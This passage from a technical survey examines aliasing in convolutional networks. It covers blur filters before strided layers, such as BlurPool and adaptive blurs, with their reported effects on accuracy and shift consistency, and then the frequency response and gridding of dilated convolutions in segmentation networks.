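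Their calculations also show that strides make the output more sensitive to small movements of bright pixels. Without strides, uniform filters spread each bright pixel into a wider and wider bell shape, and the sensitivity falls as 1/A², where A is the width of the bell. With a stride equal to the filter width, each output value counts the bright pixels in one block, so the output changes only when a pixel crosses into another block, and then it changes abruptly. On average, the sensitivity falls only as 1/A.

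Smoothing in earlier layers can still reduce aliasing as a side effect, but substantial aliasing may remain. In the segmentation network Chen and colleagues examined in 2024, a fixed 3 × 3 Gaussian blur before each downsampling step cut the average aliasing score from 9.4% to 0.27%. Both scores come from the same kind of map, so the small blur suppressed high frequencies far more than the network's own layers had.

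### Depthwise filters directly before a stride

Arizumi found clearer signs of learned anti-aliasing by inserting a trainable depthwise convolution into ResNet-50 after the last ReLU of a stage, immediately before the subsampling between stages. These filters make up the whole critical path for both branches of the following block. Plots of the 5 × 5 versions before the first such block show that they detect features and also remove the high-frequency bands.

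With trained 3 × 3 filters, this network reached 76.76% on ImageNet, against 75.43% for the original ResNet-50. Replacing them with fixed low-pass filters gave between 76.45% and 76.75%, so the two kinds were about equally useful. In another experiment, adding a 2 × 2 average in front of the trained filters made no significant difference, as we would expect if the trained filters already did most of the useful smoothing.

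Sharing one filter across all channels also worked as well as giving each channel its own. With one choice of the network's other filters, accuracy was 78.49% in both cases, and the results were equally close with two other choices. This suggests that most of the filters' benefit comes from a common blur, since we would expect a shared filter to do worse if the filters mainly detected features or preserved detail by treating each channel differently.

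Arizumi's finding is compatible with the heavy aliasing that Ribeiro and Schön measured after a strided 3 × 3 convolution in ResNet-34. An ordinary strided convolution with C input channels and 2C output channels has 2C equations for the 4C unknowns at each folded frequency, and each output can mix the inputs differently. Arizumi's depthwise filters have only C equations, and each output depends on a single input channel. Since most of the detail must be lost, a network with depthwise filters may do better to remove it than to let it fold onto the rest. This is a conjecture, because Arizumi plotted only the depthwise filters and did not compare them with ordinary strided ones.

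A further hint comes from the 2024 survey by Babaiee and colleagues, who found an unusual shape in networks with 5 × 5 depthwise kernels, a solid square placed off-centre towards a corner. In EfficientNet-B4, such squares appeared only in layer 22, one of the 18 layers with 5 × 5 kernels. This layer has a stride of 2, according to EfficientNet's published design. A solid square is a simple blur. A square two pixels wide completely blocks the frequency π, and one four pixels wide also blocks π/2. Babaiee and colleagues attribute the off-centre position to the kernel's odd width, because a block of even width can't be centred in it.

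They do not link the squares to subsampling, and their follow-up makes the link less certain. When they trained two new copies of the network for 50 epochs, layer 16 stood out instead. Layer 16 begins a new stage, as layer 22 does, but has no stride, so the change of stage might matter more than the subsampling. Comparing the frequency responses of EfficientNet's strided layers with those of neighboring layers would help settle the question.

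## Experiments that add fixed low-pass filters

A trained network's weights show what its filters do, but not whether different filters would work better. Researchers can test this by adding a fixed blur before the subsampling steps and retraining the network. If ordinary training had already produced good anti-aliasing filters, the blur should not help, and it might do some harm, because blurring twice removes more detail than blurring once. An improvement is harder to interpret, since a blur changes more than the amount of aliasing.

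### Binomial filters

Most of these experiments use binomial filters, whose weights are rows of Pascal's triangle scaled to add up to 1. The usual choices are [1, 2, 1], [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] and [1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1]. Averaging neighbouring pixels two, four or six times in a row produces them. One such averaging multiplies the amplitude of a wave of frequency ω by cos(ω/2), so a binomial filter with m weights has the response

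H(ω) = (cos(ω/2))ᵐ⁻¹.

At π/2, the Nyquist frequency for stride 2, cos(ω/2) is 1/√2, so the three responses are ½, ¼ and ⅛. Vasconcelos and colleagues write the responses as sums of cosines, but two of their printed formulas contain errors. The correct sums, before scaling, are 2 + 2cos ω, 6 + 8cos ω + 2cos 2ω and 20 + 30cos ω + 12cos 2ω + 2cos 3ω.

The table shows what each filter does to a wave at 0.4π and to the wave at 0.6π that folds onto it.

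| Weights (unscaled) | Response at π/2 | Response at 0.4π | Response at 0.6π | Alias relative to signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1 | 50% | 65% | 35% | 53% |
| 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 | 25% | 43% | 12% | 28% |
| 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1 | 12.5% | 28% | 4% | 15% |

In an image, the filter runs along the rows and then down the columns, so its horizontal and vertical frequency responses multiply. A pattern with frequency π/2 in both directions keeps 1/4, 1/16 or 1/64 of its amplitude, depending on the filter.

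### BlurPool

For max pooling, Zhang's 2019 method, BlurPool, takes the maximum at every position, blurs the result and then subsamples. For a strided convolution, it computes the convolution at every pixel, applies ReLU, then blurs and subsamples. For average pooling, it replaces the box filter with a stronger one.

In the earlier example, the dense maximum of the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 repeats the values 0, 1, 1, 1, which are the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave of amplitude 0.5 at π/2 and another of amplitude 0.25 at π. The three-weight filter halves the wave at π/2 and removes the one at π, which leaves 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75. Subsampling then gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 for the original row and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 for the shifted one. Without the blur, the results were 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, so the largest difference falls from 1 to 0.25. The remaining difference comes from the wave at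 π/2, because even positions fall on its peaks and troughs and odd positions fall on its zeros.

Zhang added blur filters with two, three or five weights to nine networks and trained them on ImageNet. All 27 combinations had higher accuracy and shift consistency than the same networks without the filters.

| Network | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered | Consistency, unfiltered | Consistency, filtered |
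|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 56.58 | 78.18 | 82.51 |
| VGG16 | 71.59 | 72.33 | 88.52 | 90.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.74 | 71.38 | 85.11 | 88.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 | 77.04 | 89.20 | 91.31 |
| ResNet-101 | 77.37 | 77.92 | 89.81 | 91.74 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43 | 75.03 | 88.81 | 90.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88 | 72.50 | 86.50 | 87.79 |

For ResNet-50, the filter raised accuracy by 0.88 points without adding any trainable weights, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 1.21 points. Longer filters increased consistency in every network but did not always increase accuracy. The five-weight filter gave the highest accuracy of the three filters in only three of the nine networks, as we would expect if longer filters also remove useful detail.

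Computing a stride-2 convolution at every pixel takes four times as much work. Zhang therefore left the first strided convolution, where the maps are largest, unfiltered in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet. His results do not show whether a blur would help there.

Zhang's experiments with a VGG network on CIFAR-10 suggest that the filter improves accuracy partly by substituting for data augmentation, the practice of training on altered copies of the images. Without randomly shifted training images, the five-weight filter raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.2% and consistency from 88.1% to 96.3%. With them, the filter lowered accuracy on unshifted images slightly, from 93.4% to 93.1%, but still raised consistency from 96.6% to 98.4%. Training on shifted images could therefore provide most of the filter's accuracy gain but not all of its consistency gain.

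### Filtering one layer at a time

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested each part of ResNet-50 separately. They placed the blur next to the trainable convolution and before the ReLU, so that any high frequencies the ReLU created would remain available until the next subsampling step. They tried blurs with three, five and seven weights, placed before the convolution, after it or on both sides. The unfiltered network reached 76.49% accuracy on ImageNet. The table gives the best and worst results of the nine variants, each averaged over three training runs.

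| Part of ResNet-50 with a blur | Trainable kernel | Best accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strided skip connections | 1 × 1 | 77.15% | 76.62% |
| Main path of strided blocks | 3 × 3 | 76.88% | 76.63% |
| Max pooling | None | 76.56% | 75.24% |
| First convolution | 7 × 7 | 76.18% | 74.63% |
| Every convolutional layer | Various | 74.20% | 61.52% |

Blurring every layer was very harmful because the losses of detail add up, even in layers where no subsampling follows. The best design put a blur at every strided layer except the first convolution and reached 77.47%. Its gain of 0.98 points is close to the 1.12 points we get by adding the best individual gains for the three kinds of layer it filters.

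Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute the pattern to how well each layer can learn to blur. A 1 × 1 filter cannot blur, so a fixed blur helps it most, while a 7 × 7 filter can learn its own. Max pooling doesn't fit this explanation. Its aliasing-critical path, the operations that could still remove high frequencies before subsampling, has no weights, yet adding a fixed blur gained at most 0.07 points.

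The loss at the first convolution has another possible explanation besides learned smoothing. When the blur came after the convolution, accuracy fell steadily as the added filter grew, from 76.10% with three weights to 75.47% with seven. This suggests that the layer was passing fine detail that later layers used, since a second blur would have changed little if the layer's own filters had already removed most of the high frequencies. The layer turns three colour channels into 64 differently filtered ones, more than enough to keep merged frequencies separable. A strided 1 × 1 convolution reads a single pixel from each 2 × 2 block, so its channels can neither blur nor separate merged frequencies. The gain at the skip connections and the loss at the first convolution therefore fit the redundancy hypothesis as well as they fit learned smoothing.

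### Other effects of a blur

A blur also widens a layer's receptive field, the area of the input that affects each output. To test whether this explained the gains, Vasconcelos and colleagues subsampled between the blur and the trainable convolution, so that the trainable weights covered twice the distance on the original grid. On the main path, accuracy was between 76.61% and 76.71%, slightly lower than with a single blur in the usual position. At the first convolution, it fell to 75.27% or less. A wider receptive field did not by itself improve accuracy in these layers.

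However, this control could not cover the skip connections, where the gain was largest, because a 1 × 1 kernel has no width to stretch. Adding a blur makes each output of a skip connection depend on nine pixels instead of one. It also lets every pixel contribute to the output and receive a gradient through the connection, including the three quarters that otherwise would do neither. Some of the gain may come from using these pixels rather than from suppressing aliases. A fixed filter that read the same nine pixels but let high frequencies through would help to separate the two effects.

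Blurring before a convolution gives the same result as blurring after it, apart from edge effects, because both operations are linear filters. The two orders compute the same function of the same trainable weights, so they also have the same gradients, contrary to Vasconcelos and colleagues' argument that blurring after the convolution smooths the gradients more usefully. Consistent with this, the measured accuracies of the two orders differed by at most 0.24 points at the strided convolutions, which gives a rough idea of how much the results vary by chance. The 0.66-point gain at the skip connections is well above that, but many of the smaller differences in the ablation are not.

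An earlier version of the work shows more directly what is lost by blurring. In *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) trained a separate ResNet-18 on each of eight image collections at 84 × 84 resolution. A three-weight blur before the first convolution raised the average validation accuracy from 75.27% to 76.96%, while removing that layer's stride raised it to 77.86%. Removing the stride avoids this layer's aliasing and keeps all the detail, although the larger maps in all the later layers may also help. A blur after the first convolution instead lowered the average to 74.18%. Since the order of the blur and the convolution should not matter, the two versions probably differed in some other way.

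### EfficientNet, augmentation and missing frequencies

Fixed filters helped EfficientNet-B0 about a quarter as much as ResNet-50. EfficientNet-B0's accuracy rose from 76.40% to 76.65% with three-weight filters and to 76.58% with five-weight ones. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that the automated search that produced EfficientNet's design may have partly avoided aliasing.

They also tested whether data augmentation could replace the filters. They trained four versions of ResNet-50 with RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen distortions to the training images. Training lasted 180 epochs, twice as long as in the layer-by-layer tests.

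| Training | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.36% | 77.76% |
| RandAugment | 77.32% | 78.45% |

The filters added 1.13 points to the augmented network and 0.40 to the network with ordinary training. They should have added less to the augmented network if augmentation had taught it to suppress aliasing. (An appendix gives 78.85% for filters and augmentation together, but in the 2020 version this figure belongs to a network that also used a smooth activation function.) The gain of 0.40 points with ordinary training is less than half the gain after 90 epochs, so longer training may make up for part of what the filters provide.

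The same four networks then classified test images with one of 16 frequency bands removed at a time. All four depended most on the lowest frequencies. The filtered network was more accurate than the unfiltered one whichever band was missing, and so was the network that combined filters with RandAugment. The network trained only with RandAugment did better than the unfiltered one when the lowest frequencies were missing, but worse when any other band was. Repeating the test with 8 or 32 bands gave similar results.

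This result shows that augmentation and filtering change a network in different ways. It is weaker evidence about aliasing, because the filtered networks were already more accurate on complete images and would probably have kept some of that lead after a frequency band was removed. The test also removes frequencies from the input image, while much of the aliasing affects frequencies that the network creates in its own feature maps.

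### Corrupted images

Filters also make networks more robust to corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains test images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and compression. The usual score, mean corruption error, measures a network's errors relative to AlexNet's, and lower is better. In Zhang's experiments, the five-weight filter reduced ResNet-50's score from 76.4 to 73.4.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reported a score of 70.0 for their filtered ResNet-50 in 2021, compared with 76.7 for the published baseline and 73.4 for BlurPool (lower is better). Most of the 6.7-point improvement over the published baseline came from how they trained the network. The 2020 version of the paper includes an unfiltered ResNet-50 that they trained themselves, which scored 71.4, so training accounts for 5.3 points and the filters for 1.4. The 2021 paper leaves this unfiltered network out of its 90-epoch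 comparison.

The comparison with BlurPool has the same problem, since the paper's unfiltered network also scored better than Zhang's filtered one. Filtering only the skip connections improved the score from 71.4 to 70.9 (lower is better). Filtering only the main path or only max pooling made it slightly worse, at 71.6 and 72.0 respectively.

### How much to blur in segmentation

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested how much blurring helps segmentation by adding Gaussian blurs of different sizes before each downsampling step in a ResNet-50 model for street scenes. They also tried a nearly ideal filter, which transforms the feature map into frequencies, sets everything above a cutoff to zero and transforms it back. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, and separately measured the overlap near object boundaries.

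| Filter before downsampling | Aliasing score | Overlap | Boundary overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4% | 78.1% | 61.8% |
| 3 × 3 blur | 0.27% | 78.8% | 62.3% |
| 5 × 5 blur | 0.16% | 78.7% | 62.2% |
| 7 × 7 blur | 0.14% | 78.2% | 61.7% |
| Sharp cutoff at 0.5π | 0% | 78.6% | 62.7% |
| Sharp cutoff at 0.71π | 0% | 79.3% | 62.6% |
| Sharp cutoff at 0.8π | 3.17% | 79.1% | 62.1% |

The 7 × 7 blur reduced the aliasing score only slightly more than the 3 × 3 blur did, but it lost almost all of the gain in accuracy. If accuracy depended only on reducing aliasing, the larger blurs would have been at least as accurate.

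The sharp filters are more informative about channel redundancy. A filter with its cutoff at 0.71π has an aliasing score of zero, although frequencies between 0.5π and 0.71π still fold. Letting this band through gave an overlap of 79.3%, compared with 78.6% when the filter removed everything that could fold, so some content was apparently more useful aliased than absent. We would expect this if the extra output channels of these layers kept part of the folded information separable, but the added detail may instead outweigh the distortion. The differences are small, and Chen and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Accuracy also rose and fell between neighbouring cutoffs, and was 78.9% at the setting between 0.71π and 0.8π.

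### Blurs that training can change

A fixed blur applies the same filter at every position. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, replaced it with a content-adaptive blur, in which a small extra layer uses the feature map to predict a separate filter for each position. The layer divides the channels into eight groups and gives each group its own filters. Each filter's weights are positive and add up to 1, so a filter can range from an even average to one that leaves the map almost unchanged. The trained layer blurred most around fine detail, such as branches and the outlines of birds, and least in smooth areas.

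In ResNet-101 on ImageNet, the adaptive blur was better than a fixed blur of the same size.

| Blur in ResNet-101 | Accuracy | Shift consistency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Fixed 3 × 3 | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| Fixed 5 × 5 | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive 3 × 3 | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive 5 × 5 | 78.6% | 92.2% |

The fixed 5 × 5 blur again shows the harm from losing detail, since it made the network more stable but no more accurate. The adaptive layer's advantage may come partly from its added trainable weights and non-linearity, which make the network more powerful. To test this, Zou and colleagues widened an unfiltered ResNet-18 to 12.90 million parameters. It reached 67.7% accuracy, against 68.0% for an adaptive network with 12.60 million. They describe the gain from widening as only 0.1 points, but elsewhere they give 66.5% for the ordinary ResNet-18. If both figures refer to the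 same baseline, widening alone produced 1.2 of the 1.5 points.

Zou and colleagues raised segmentation overlap on Cityscapes from 78.5% to 78.9% with a fixed blur and to 79.5% with the adaptive one. When Chen and colleagues compared the two in their own model in 2024, the adaptive blur reached only 78.9% against 78.8% for the fixed blur, and it needed about 13% more computation.

Ordinary training can make an anti-aliasing filter less effective at keeping predictions stable under shifts. Zhang initialized trainable filters with his fixed weights and required only that they stay symmetric. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 held up, but shift consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% with three weights and from 98.4% to 97.3% with five. Zou and colleagues found something similar when their layer predicted one filter for the whole image. A small ResNet-18 with this layer had a consistency of 78.7%, compared with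 79.8% with a fixed blur and 79.1% with no blur. Ordinary training optimizes for correct labels, and in these cases it produced less stable filters than the fixed blur, even though Zhang's filters started there and Zou's could easily have reached it.

Adding fixed blurs can also change the filters a network learns. Zhang found that the learned filters throughout his VGG network became smoother, and more so with stronger blurs, although the network could in principle have undone the blurs by sharpening its feature maps beforehand. *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights* (2025) found that the average kernels of anti-aliased ResNets were significantly more symmetric than those of ordinary networks, where some of the average kernels at or near downsampling layers are strongly lopsided.

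### Newer networks

*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* includes a new test of the three-weight blur on CIFAR-10, with ten training runs for each network.

| Network | Accuracy, unfiltered | Accuracy, filtered | Consistency, unfiltered | Consistency, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.96% | 94.28% | 90.88% | 98.10% |
| ResNet-20 | 89.76% | 91.56% | 90.83% | 96.53% |
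| ResNet-50 | 90.05% | 94.12% | 88.96% | 97.38% |
| ResNet-56 | 91.40% | 92.98% | 91.89% | 96.90% |

Accuracy varied by only 0.2 to 0.3 points between runs, so chance cannot explain these gains. The gains are much larger than on ImageNet, but the unfiltered networks may have been easy to improve, because ResNet-50 without filters was less accurate than the much smaller ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, the blur raised ResNet-18's accuracy by only 1.3 points, from 75.59% to 76.85%.

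Recent designs often address aliasing throughout the network, because blurring before subsampling doesn't remove aliasing from other sources. *UNet-AF* (2026) modifies the UNet, a network that shrinks an image in steps and then enlarges it. It replaces max pooling with blur pooling, filters the enlarging steps and the activation functions, and changes the normalisation layers.

*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) applies a similar idea to vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and relate them through attention. The alias-free version of a small transformer, XCiT-Nano, classified 70.5% of unshifted ImageNet images correctly, compared with 70.4% for the original. Consistency under whole-pixel shifts rose from 83.7% to 99.2%. Anti-aliasing can therefore make a network far more stable without making it more accurate, so a small change in accuracy is weak evidence of how much aliasing there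 was.

Chen and colleagues proposed spatial frequency modulation in 2025 as an alternative to blurring. On ADE20K, a segmentation dataset of varied scenes, it raised the overlap between predicted and labeled regions by 1.5 points for a model built on Swin Transformer and by 1.4 points for InternImage, a recent CNN.

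## Analysis and tests of dilated layers

A blur before a stride reduces aliasing but also removes detail. Segmentation networks need that detail, so their designers often drop some of the strides instead. Each later filter would then cover a smaller part of the image, so they spread its weights out. In a dilated convolution with a rate of r, neighbouring weights are r pixels apart. A 3 × 3 kernel with a rate of 2 spans 25 pixels and reads 9 of them.

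A dilated layer without a stride does not fold any frequency onto another, so whether it loses high frequencies depends mostly on the layers around it, though researchers often write that dilated layers lose them.

### The frequency response of a dilated kernel

With three weights h₋₁, h₀ and h₁, a dilated layer computes

y[n] = h₋₁x[n − r] + h₀x[n] + h₁x[n + r].

If the input is the wave e^{iωn}, the output is the same wave multiplied by h₋₁e^{−irω} + h₀ + h₁e^{irω}. This factor is the dilated layer's response, and it equals H(rω), the ordinary kernel's response at r times the frequency. *Upsampling layers for music source separation* (2021) derives the general rule that spacing the values of any sequence M places apart, with zeros in between, turns its spectrum X(ω) into X(Mω).

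Because H repeats every 2π, H(rω) repeats every 2π/r, so the layer multiplies waves at ω and ω + 2π/r by the same factor. At rate 2, this applies to the waves at 0.1π and 0.9π, because a real wave at 0.9π also has a component at −0.9π, which is π below 0.1π.

The table shows the percentage of a wave's amplitude that the blur (1, 2, 1)/4 lets through at three rates.

| Rate | 0 | 0.1π | 0.5π | 0.9π | π |
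|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 90 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | 65 | 100 | 65 | 100 |

At dilation rate 1 the filter removes the alternating row 1, −1, 1, −1, but at rate 2 it passes that row unchanged and removes the wave at 0.5π instead. This is because dilation narrows the low-pass curve around zero frequency and adds a copy of it at the top of the frequency range.

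Each wave still comes out at its own frequency, so the layer causes no aliasing. *Aliasing in Convnets* treats a dilated layer as an ordinary one whose kernel contains zeros, and in its analysis all aliasing terms vanish when the stride is 1. The formula H(rω) also implies that dilation cannot make a layer's channels less informative. As ω runs through all frequencies, rω does too, so the dilated channels have the same strongest and weakest combined response as the ordinary ones. Filters that together preserve every input at dilation rate 1 therefore do so at any rate, apart from edge effects.

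### Subgrids that never mix

A dilated convolution is also an ordinary convolution on several smaller maps. To see this, write each position as n = rm + s, where s is the remainder after division by r. The output is then

y[rm + s] = Σₖ h[k] x[r(m + k) + s],

and every input on the right has the same remainder s. Wang and Ji (2018), in *Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction*, describe the computation in three steps: split the map into subgrids, apply the ordinary kernel to each, and interleave the results. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with a rate of 2 splits a 10 × 10 map into four 5 × 5 subgrids. Without padding, the kernel turns each of these into a 3 × 3 map, and interleaving the four gives a 6 × 6 output.

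Each subgrid is an aliased copy of the feature map. Together, the subgrids are the map's polyphase components and contain all of its values, so interleaving the results cancels the aliasing.

One problem with stacking dilated layers is that an image's subgrids can stay separate. ReLU, 1 × 1 convolutions and skip connections don't mix them, because each works on one position at a time. With rates 2, 2, 2, the network processes an image's four subgrids as if they were four separate small images. The same happens with rates 2, 4, 8, because all three are even. In general, the spacing of the separate subgrids is the greatest common divisor of the rates.

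Neighbouring outputs therefore come from different subgrids. On a smooth area the subgrids are nearly identical and the outputs agree. Near fine detail they differ, and the output can alternate from one pixel to the next, which researchers call gridding. Yu, Koltun and Funkhouser (2017), in *Dilated Residual Networks*, illustrate this with a map that contains a single active pixel. In one dimension, with the kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 and all values in sixteenths, it looks like this:

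| Position | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one layer of rate 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| After two layers of rate 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| After a layer of rate 2 and one of rate 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

More layers of rate 2 would widen the pattern but never fill the odd positions. A single ordinary layer fills them at once.

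Neighbouring outputs of a dilated network match what a strided network would compute from shifted copies of the input. If a designer removes a stride of 2 and doubles the dilation rates of all later layers, keeping the weights, the even outputs are the original network's outputs. The odd outputs are what the original network would have produced if its stride had kept the odd positions. Gridding therefore shows how much the strided network's output depends on which positions its stride keeps.

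### Dilated Residual Networks

Yu and colleagues converted ResNets into dilated networks by removing the strides at the start of the last two stages and using dilation rates of 2 and 4 in the layers that followed. The resulting network, DRN-A, has the same number of weights but produces final feature maps of 28 × 28 instead of 7 × 7 for a 224 × 224 image. These maps showed clear grid patterns.

"Dilated Residual Networks" made three further changes to remove the grids. The first replaced the early max pooling with convolutions, because the paper found that pooling produced strong high-frequency activations that later layers passed on. The second added a block of rate 2 and a block of rate 1 at the end of the network, which gave DRN-B. Grids remained because the skip connections carried the old grid past the smoothing filters. The third removed the skip connections from the added blocks, which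 gave DRN-C.

Yu and colleagues trained the networks on ImageNet and also used them, without further training, to draw boxes around objects. A box counted as correct only if its overlap with the true box was above one half.

| Network | Weights (millions) | Classification error | Localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.7 | 30.43% | 61.5% |
| DRN-A-18 | 11.7 | 28.00% | 54.6% |
| DRN-B-26 | 21.1 | 25.19% | 53.8% |
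| DRN-C-26 | 21.1 | 24.86% | 52.3% |
| DRN-A-34 | 21.8 | 24.81% | 55.5% |
| DRN-A-50 | 25.6 | 22.94% | 54.0% |
| DRN-C-42 | 31.2 | 22.94% | 50.7% |

Removing the two strides helped even though the grids remained. The effect of removing the grids is harder to judge, because DRN-C-26 has nearly twice the weights of DRN-A-18. DRN-A-34 is a fairer comparison because it has about as many weights as DRN-C-26. The two classify equally well, so the extra capacity could explain the whole gain in classification. But DRN-C-26 is 3.2 points better at localisation, which capacity does not explain. The step from B to C, which changes only the skip connections, reduced the localisation error by 1.5 points and the classification error by 0.3.

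Segmentation on Cityscapes gave a similar result. DRN-C-26 reached 68.0% overlap between predicted and true regions, compared with 67.3% for the larger DRN-A-50. DRN-A-50's predictions contained visible grids even though its training labels covered every pixel.

### Rates without a common factor

Choosing the rates so that the subgrids mix can also prevent gridding, without extra layers. *Understanding Convolution for Semantic Segmentation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the name "gridding", replaced the rates 2, 2, 2 with 1, 2, 3. The two stacks reach equally far, but for a kernel with three weights they differ in the number of paths from each input position to the central output.

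| Distance from the centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates 2, 2, 2 | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rates 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rates 1, 2, 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In an image, dilation rates of 2, 2, 2 leave out at least 75% of the positions around each output. This percentage applies to a single output, not the whole map, because neighbouring outputs use the pixels that output skips.

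Wang and colleagues' rule is that the rates in a group should not share a common factor. They also limit the gaps between the positions that a stack reads. Working backwards from Mₙ = rₙ for the last layer, they compute

Mᵢ = max[Mᵢ₊₁ − 2rᵢ, Mᵢ₊₁ − 2(Mᵢ₊₁ − rᵢ), rᵢ]

and require M₂ to be no larger than the kernel's width. With three weights, the rates 1, 2, 5 pass with M₂ = 2, while 1, 2, 9 fail with M₂ = 5 and skip the positions at distances 4 and 5. The formula can't replace the rule about common factors, though. The rates 2, 2, 2 also give M₂ = 2, and they miss every odd position.

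Wang and colleagues tested different rates in the last two stages of a ResNet-101 on Cityscapes.

| Rates in the last two stages | Growth of the receptive field (pixels) | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 throughout | 54 | 72.9% |
| 2 and 1 in alternation | 88 | 75.0% |
| 2, then 4 (the starting network) | 116 | 75.7% |
| Mostly 1, 2, 3 repeated, then 3, 4, 5 | 116 | 75.4% |
| Mostly 1, 2, 5, 9 repeated, then 5, 9, 17 | 256 | 76.4% |

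Using dilation rates 1, 2, 3 removed the strong grid patterns in the starting network's predictions but lowered overlap by 0.3 points. Only the version with a much larger receptive field improved on the starting network. The table therefore supports the benefit of a larger receptive field more strongly than the benefit of mixing the subgrids.

Wang and Ji later tried the mixed rates in DeepLabv2, a segmentation network that also uses ResNet-101. On PASCAL VOC 2012 photographs, the overlap fell from 75.1% to 74.5%, and from 71.7% to 71.3% without extra pretraining. They suggest the method needs to be combined with other changes to the network.

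### Smoothing each dilated layer

Wang and Ji propose two remedies that change each dilated layer separately, whatever the rates of the layers around it. The first adds a small filter before the layer, 3 × 3 for rate 2 and 7 × 7 for rate 4, and uses the same filter for every channel. The second mixes the subgrids after the kernel has processed them, so that each new subgrid is a weighted sum of all the old ones. The weights form a 4 × 4 table at rate 2 and a 16 × 16 table at rate 4. Over 26 dilated layers, the filters add 354 weights and the tables add 1,136, in a network with millions of weights.

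At rate 2, mixing the subgrids is equivalent to cutting the output into fixed 2 × 2 blocks and mixing the four values in each. Shifting the image by one pixel moves values into different blocks, so the layer is not equivariant to such shifts, unlike a plain dilated convolution. Wang and Ji found that some grid structure remained visible with this method, and they attribute it to the blocks.

Ziegler, Fritsche and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Smoothing of Dilated Convolutions for Image Segmentation*, replaced the learned filter with a fixed one, either a plain average over r pixels, where r is the dilation rate, or a Gaussian. The average suits the problem well because its response is zero at 2π/r and its multiples, the frequencies that a dilated kernel treats like a constant.

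Both groups tested their methods in DeepLabv2 on PASCAL VOC 2012.

| Change to DeepLabv2 | Overlap, 2018 study | Overlap, 2019 study | Extra training time, 2019 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 72.0% | – |
| Learned filter before each dilated layer | 75.4% | 72.5% | 24.9% |
| Learned mixing of subgrids | 75.4% | 73.0% | 13.8% |
| Fixed average before each dilated layer | – | 72.7% | 4.3% |
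| Fixed Gaussian before each dilated layer | – | 72.9% | 5.6% |

Every method helped a little, and the fixed filters did about as well as the learned ones. On Cityscapes, Wang and Ji gained 0.5 and 0.8 points, while Ziegler and colleagues gained at most 0.3, with the plain average, and 0.05 with the Gaussian. Ziegler and colleagues also had one network learn the weights of a mixture of the average, the Gaussian, a learned filter and no filter. The weight on "no filter" fell from the start of training but did not reach zero.

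### Dilation that varies across the image

*Frequency-Adaptive Dilated Convolution for Semantic Segmentation* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small convolution to predict a dilation rate for each pixel. An added training objective pushes the rates up in the quarter of pixels with the least high-frequency power and down in the quarter with the most. The trained network used small rates at the edges of cars and people and large ones inside objects and in the background.

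The method also splits each kernel into its average and the remainder and rescales the two for each image, so that a channel can respond more strongly to detail. Before the convolution, it divides the feature map into four frequency bands and reweights them at each position. On average, this reweighting kept the lowest band at full strength and reduced the highest, from π/2 to π, to 34%.

With a dilated ResNet-50, the combined method raised the Cityscapes overlap of PSPNet from 77.8% to 80.4% and that of DeepLabV3+ from 79.2% to 80.3%, while adding about half a million weights. Deformable convolution, which lets a kernel read from freely chosen positions, reached 79.7% and 79.9% in the same networks, so another method that adapts where the kernel reads achieved most of the PSPNet gain. The band reweighting also helped networks without fixed dilation, raising InternImage from 47.9% to 48.7%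 on ADE20K. These results support adapting a network to local detail, but they don't measure how much of the benefit came from less gridding.

Chen and colleagues justify the method by arguing that a kernel dilated by D has only 1/D of its former bandwidth and can't accurately capture frequencies above π/D. This argument describes only the first hump of the frequency response and leaves out the copies at higher frequencies. In the example above, it gives the blur at rate 4 a limit of π/4, but that blur passes the waves at 0.5π and π in full. A better reason to use small rates near edges is that the blur at rate 4 can't distinguish these waves from a constant, while a smaller rate can.

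### Rates chosen in 2025 and 2026

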